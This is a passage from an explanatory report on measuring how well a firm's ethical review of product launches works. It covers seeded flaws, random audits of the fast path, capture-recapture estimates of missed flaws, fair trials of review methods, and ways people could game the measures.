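| Human review | Mixed: reviewers have found serious flaws, but many written assessments miss the main risks | In proportion to the launches reviewed |
| Release block | Indirect: known flaws have reached users because a manager could launch anyway | With each launch it delays |
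| Override log | Weak: researchers recommend one, but nobody has compared results with and without it | With each serious objection |

The parts with the weakest evidence are also among the cheapest, so the firm risks little by trying them. Human review costs the most and is the hardest to expand. If launches rose by 30% and the firm kept the same routing shares, it would need 23 reviewers instead of 18.

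Reusable tests avoid some of that growth. Suppose a test takes 80 hours to build, and a tester needs half an hour per launch to read its results. Building it and using it on 200 launches takes 180 hours, or less than an hour per launch. Microsoft did something like this after releasing its first image model. The team turned what it had learned into a testing platform, used it for the second model, and contributed to a growing library of tests.

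A release block is easy to build but can easily lose support within the company. Huang reported in *Meta Curbs Privacy Teams’ Sway Over Product Releases* that Meta had reduced its privacy teams' influence after executives complained that reviews slowed launches. A firm that blocks hundreds of harmless features will probably face the same complaint. It should block only for serious harms that have a clear test, and let reviewers handle the rest by persuasion.

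### Pre-approved designs

A pre-approved design is a ready-made way to build a common function, with safeguards that the product team can't remove without review. For example, a design for sharing could show the user who will be able to see an item, keep shared pages out of search engines, and let the user stop sharing it. A team that adopts the design unchanged can use the fast path. If the team no longer shows users who will see the item, or adds a public feed, the feature goes to a reviewer.

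The closest real example is Meta's set of several hundred reusable requirements, such as deleting a user's data within a certain time after a request. Meta says it has built standard technical solutions to meet these requirements and continuously checks that the solutions work. When a new kind of product doesn't fit any existing requirement, senior specialists decide what it must do, and the company turns their decision into a new requirement. Meta doesn't say how many products failed the checks, or how many passed and still harmed someone.

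If a design takes 120 hours to develop and review, and each use replaces an eight-hour review, it breaks even after 15 uses. After 40 uses, it has saved 200 hours, minus the time spent keeping it up to date.

The same repetition also spreads mistakes. If the sharing design has a confusing label, every product that uses it will confuse people in the same way. The firm should give each design a high-stakes review, test it with users, and list the features that use it so that one fix can be applied to all of them. An approval should expire after a year, or sooner if an incident suggests the design may be flawed.

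Two designs that are safe separately can be dangerous together. A photo editor may be harmless when pictures stay on the phone, as may a public sharing button for recipes, but a feature that combines them lets someone alter a classmate's photo and show it to the whole school. The routing form should record which approved designs a feature combines, and a person should review any combination that nobody has reviewed before.

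### Measuring detection with seeded cases

The firm can estimate what share of flaws its reviewers detect by slipping launches with known flaws into their queue. Suppose it sends 50 a year and reviewers name the flaw in 30. The estimated detection rate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 46% to 72%. With only 50 cases a year, the firm can tell that the rate is well below 90%, but not whether it has risen from 60% to 65%.

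The best seeded cases come from real launches. The firm takes the documents as they were before somebody found and fixed a serious flaw, changes the names, and gives them to reviewers who never saw the original. Reviewers should know that the queue contains some seeded cases, but not which ones. Each seeded case needs a mark that the release system can read but reviewers can't see, so that nobody can launch it by accident.

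Farrag (2026), in *The Elephant-Goldfish Model for software design review*, used seeded flaws to test AI reviewers. Each of 47 software design documents contained nine flaws of three kinds:

- decisions that had disappeared from the document;
- requirements that contradicted an agreement recorded only in the conversation behind the document;
- errors that a reader could see in the document itself.

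An AI reviewer with only the document found 62% of the missing decisions. The same model found 95% when it also had the conversation. Detection of broken agreements improved far more, from 1 to 416 out of 423 attempts. Access to the conversation made almost no difference to detection of the visible errors.

These were software flaws, and AI models also wrote the test material and scored the results. Even so, the lesson probably applies to people reviewing ethical flaws. If a team agreed to delete retouched photos immediately but its design document says "after 30 days", a reviewer who reads only the document can't know that the team broke its promise. The firm should give reviewers the notes and messages in which the team made its decisions.

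Detection rates measured with seeded cases will tend to be too high, because the firm can plant only flaws it already understands. Reviewers may also read more carefully when they expect a test, though this is welcome in daily work. If 90 seriously flawed launches reach 18 reviewers in a year, each reviewer sees only about five, so seeded cases give them more practice at recognising serious flaws.

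### Auditing the fast path

Seeded cases test only the review queue, so the firm also audits the 8,500 launches that skip it. It picks 300 of them at random and has an auditor examine each for four hours. If the auditors find no serious flaws, the usual formula puts the 95% upper limit on the rate of serious flaws at about 1%, or 85 launches.

If the firm has only 100 seriously flawed launches a year, a clean audit is consistent with ten of them being on the fast path, which would mean 90% coverage, or with 85, which would mean 15%. With ten on the fast path, a sample of 300 would miss all of them about 70% of the time. To rule out as many as ten, the firm would have to audit about 2,200 launches, which would take five and a half reviewers.

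Auditors also miss some flaws. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) develops methods that account for these misses. In the simplest case, the firm divides the upper limit by the auditors' detection rate. If they spot 60% of flaws, the limit rises from 1% to nearly 1.7%, or about 140 launches.

The audits are still worth 1,200 hours, because they would expose a routing system that was failing badly. If 5% of fast-path launches had serious flaws, the auditors would almost certainly find several. If an AI tool also reads the fast-path launches, the firm should report the tool's findings separately, since the launches it flags aren't a random sample.

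### Estimating the flaws that nobody found

Two reviewers who work separately can provide a clue to how much both of them missed. Suppose they examine the same 40 launches. The first finds 20 serious flaws, the second finds 15, and ten appear on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the flaws that the first had found. If the second finds half of all flaws, the 15 on that list must be half of the total:

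20 × 15 ÷ 10 = 30

Together they found 25 different flaws, so the estimate implies that five remain unseen. Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate animal populations. They catch and mark some animals, release them, and count how many marked ones are in a second catch.

Software engineers adopted capture-recapture for inspections in 1992, according to Petersson, Thelin and colleagues (2004) in *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) describes an early use in which Eick and colleagues applied the method to 13 reviews of feature requirements or designs. The true number of defects was unknown, so those reviews couldn't show whether the method's estimates were right.

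With so few flaws, the estimate is imprecise. *Confidence intervals for capture-recapture estimations in software inspections* (Thelin, Petersson and Runeson, 2002) recommends reporting an interval instead of a single number. In the example, a rough 95% interval runs from the 25 flaws already found to about 36.

Shared blind spots cause a bigger error. The formula assumes that one reviewer's chance of finding a flaw doesn't depend on whether the other found it, but some flaws are harder for everyone to find. Suppose the 40 launches also contain 20 harms that only someone familiar with teenage group chats would recognise, and neither reviewer is. Their lists stay the same, and the formula still gives 30 when the true number is 50.

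Farrag's results show how large this error can get. One AI model read each document three times. Of the 141 missing decisions, it found 79 every time, 19 some of the time, and 43 never. Applying the formula to an average pair of readings gives a total of about 95 missing decisions, which would suggest the model had found nearly all of them. Repeated readings by one model are an extreme case, but two reviewers with the same training and checklist may have a milder version of the problem.

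Studies of human inspectors had similar results. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* found that with fewer than four inspectors, no version of the method was accurate enough, and the estimates were substantially too low. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam also found underestimates and proposed using past experience to correct them. The firm could get that experience from its seeded cases. If the formula estimates 24 flaws in a set that contains 30, the firm knows roughly how far to raise its other estimates.

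The person comparing the lists can also distort the estimate. If they mistake two pairs of different flaws for matches, the overlap rises from 10 to 12 and the estimate falls from 30 to 25. The firm should treat the formula's estimate as a minimum and use reviewers with different backgrounds. A second standard review of 40 launches would take 320 hours.

### Better detection or more action

Suppose 100 of the 10,000 launches have serious flaws, and the invented rates from the start still apply: 0.9 for coverage, 0.6 for detection, 0.7 for action and 0.9 for persistence.

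| Change | Calculation | Flawed launches prevented |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.9 | 34 |
| Detection rises to 0.8 | 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9 | 45 |
| Action rises to 0.95 | 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.95 × 0.9 | 46 |
| Both | 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.95 × 0.9 | 62 |

The two improvements have almost the same effect because each raises its rate by about a third of its starting value, but they require very different amounts of work. One way to reach a detection rate of 0.8 is to give every reviewed launch a second, independent reviewer who catches half of what the first one missed. That would take another 27,600 hours, or 17 more reviewers, to prevent 11 more flawed launches. If the reviewers shared blind spots and the second caught only a quarter of the missed flaws, detection would rise to 0.7 and the system would prevent six more flawed launches.

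Raising the rate of action to 0.95 means fixing, delaying or cancelling about 14 more launches whose flaws reviewers have already named. If each repair takes a product team 200 hours, the total is about 2,700 hours. Reviewers will also delay some harmless features. Even if these delays were as frequent as justified ones and took as many hours, the total would be about 5,400 hours, a fifth of the time the extra reviewers would need.

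These figures leave out lost sales, which could be large for an important product. They also depend on the starting rates. A firm that already acts on 95% of serious findings has almost nothing to gain from acting on more of them and should spend its money on detection. A firm that overrules three in ten should probably start with the release block, although this takes power away from the managers who would have to approve it. Hiring reviewers may be easier for them to accept.

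### A fair trial of two review methods

If the firm wants to know whether questions about particular users work better than its current checklist, it needs to try both methods on the same material. Reviewers' opinions aren't enough, and a comparison of this year's flaws with last year's would also reflect changes in the features.

It could prepare 40 launch files with three seeded flaws each and randomly assign half of its 18 reviewers to each method. One reviewer from each group examines each file, so both methods are tested on the same 120 flaws. At eight hours each, the reviews take 640 hours, plus the time to prepare the files. Reviewers shouldn't switch methods halfway through, because someone who has learned the questions can't forget them when using the checklist.

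People who don't know which method produced a list then decide whether it names each flaw. To check these judges, the firm also asks them about sham flaws that aren't in the file. In Farrag's main comparison, the AI judges wrongly marked only 26 of 2,256 shams as found. They had credited too many under an earlier set of instructions, which Farrag had to rewrite after the experiment started. The choice of instructions affected one of the main comparisons, so it is worth testing the scoring on a few files beforehand.

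The firm should also decide in advance how large a difference would matter. Farrag chose 15 percentage points. A simple trial needs about 80 flaws per method to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 60% to 80%. This trial has 120, but results from the same reviewer tend to be similar, so it is less powerful than a simple trial of that size. The analysis has to account for this similarity, or one unusually good reviewer could make a method seem better than it is.

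Review time and the number of findings matter as much as detection. Farrag compared a five-stage AI review with a single AI reviewer, neither of which was given the conversation. The five stages took about nine minutes and found 45% of the seeded flaws, while the single reviewer took less than two minutes and found 50%. Three single reviews combined found 54%, but produced about 69 findings per document for someone to read. A firm that counted only detected flaws would choose the three reviews and overlook the extra reading.

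If one method does better, the firm can try it on real launches. It should randomly assign each product team, rather than each launch, to a method, because a team that learns new questions from one review will use them in the next. Neither group should get less protection than before, and reviewers must report any serious flaw they find, whichever method they use.

A live trial is too small to measure how well each review method catches serious flaws. If two methods each received 25 seriously flawed launches in a year, and one caught 15 and the other 20, the difference could easily be chance. The trial can measure how often teams change their designs to reduce a serious harm, how long launches wait, and how often managers overrule the reviewer.

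### How people could game the measures

Any of these measures can become misleading once somebody's bonus depends on it. Most of the tricks don't even require lying.

| Measure | How someone could improve it artificially | Countermeasure |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Split a risky feature into small launches that each qualify for the fast path | Route everything that users will see together as one feature |
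| Detection in seeded cases | Plant obvious flaws, or warn colleagues about a seeded case | Have outsiders choose the flaws, and retire each case after use |
| Random audits | Choose harmless launches, or examine them carelessly | Let software draw the sample, and hide seeded cases in it |
| Capture-recapture | Let the two reviewers compare notes, which increases the overlap | Lock each list before anyone sees the other |
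| Action | Call trivial flaws serious because they are easy to fix, or downgrade the ones nobody wants to fix | Fix the severity rating before the team responds, and have outsiders check a sample |
| Persistence | Adjust the feature until it passes the known test messages | Write new messages for every repeat test |
| Trial of two methods | Give the preferred method to the best reviewers, or choose the success measure afterwards | Assign reviewers at random and write down the measure first |

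Reviewers can also raise their detection rate by listing every conceivable harm. A list of 60 harms will probably include the seeded flaw, but a product team that receives it won't know what to fix. The firm can discourage this by counting only the five most serious concerns on each list.

The people who run the review shouldn't produce the figures that determine whether they keep their budget. An internal audit team could choose the seeded cases, draw the random samples and calculate the rates. At the invented firm, this might take one person half the year.
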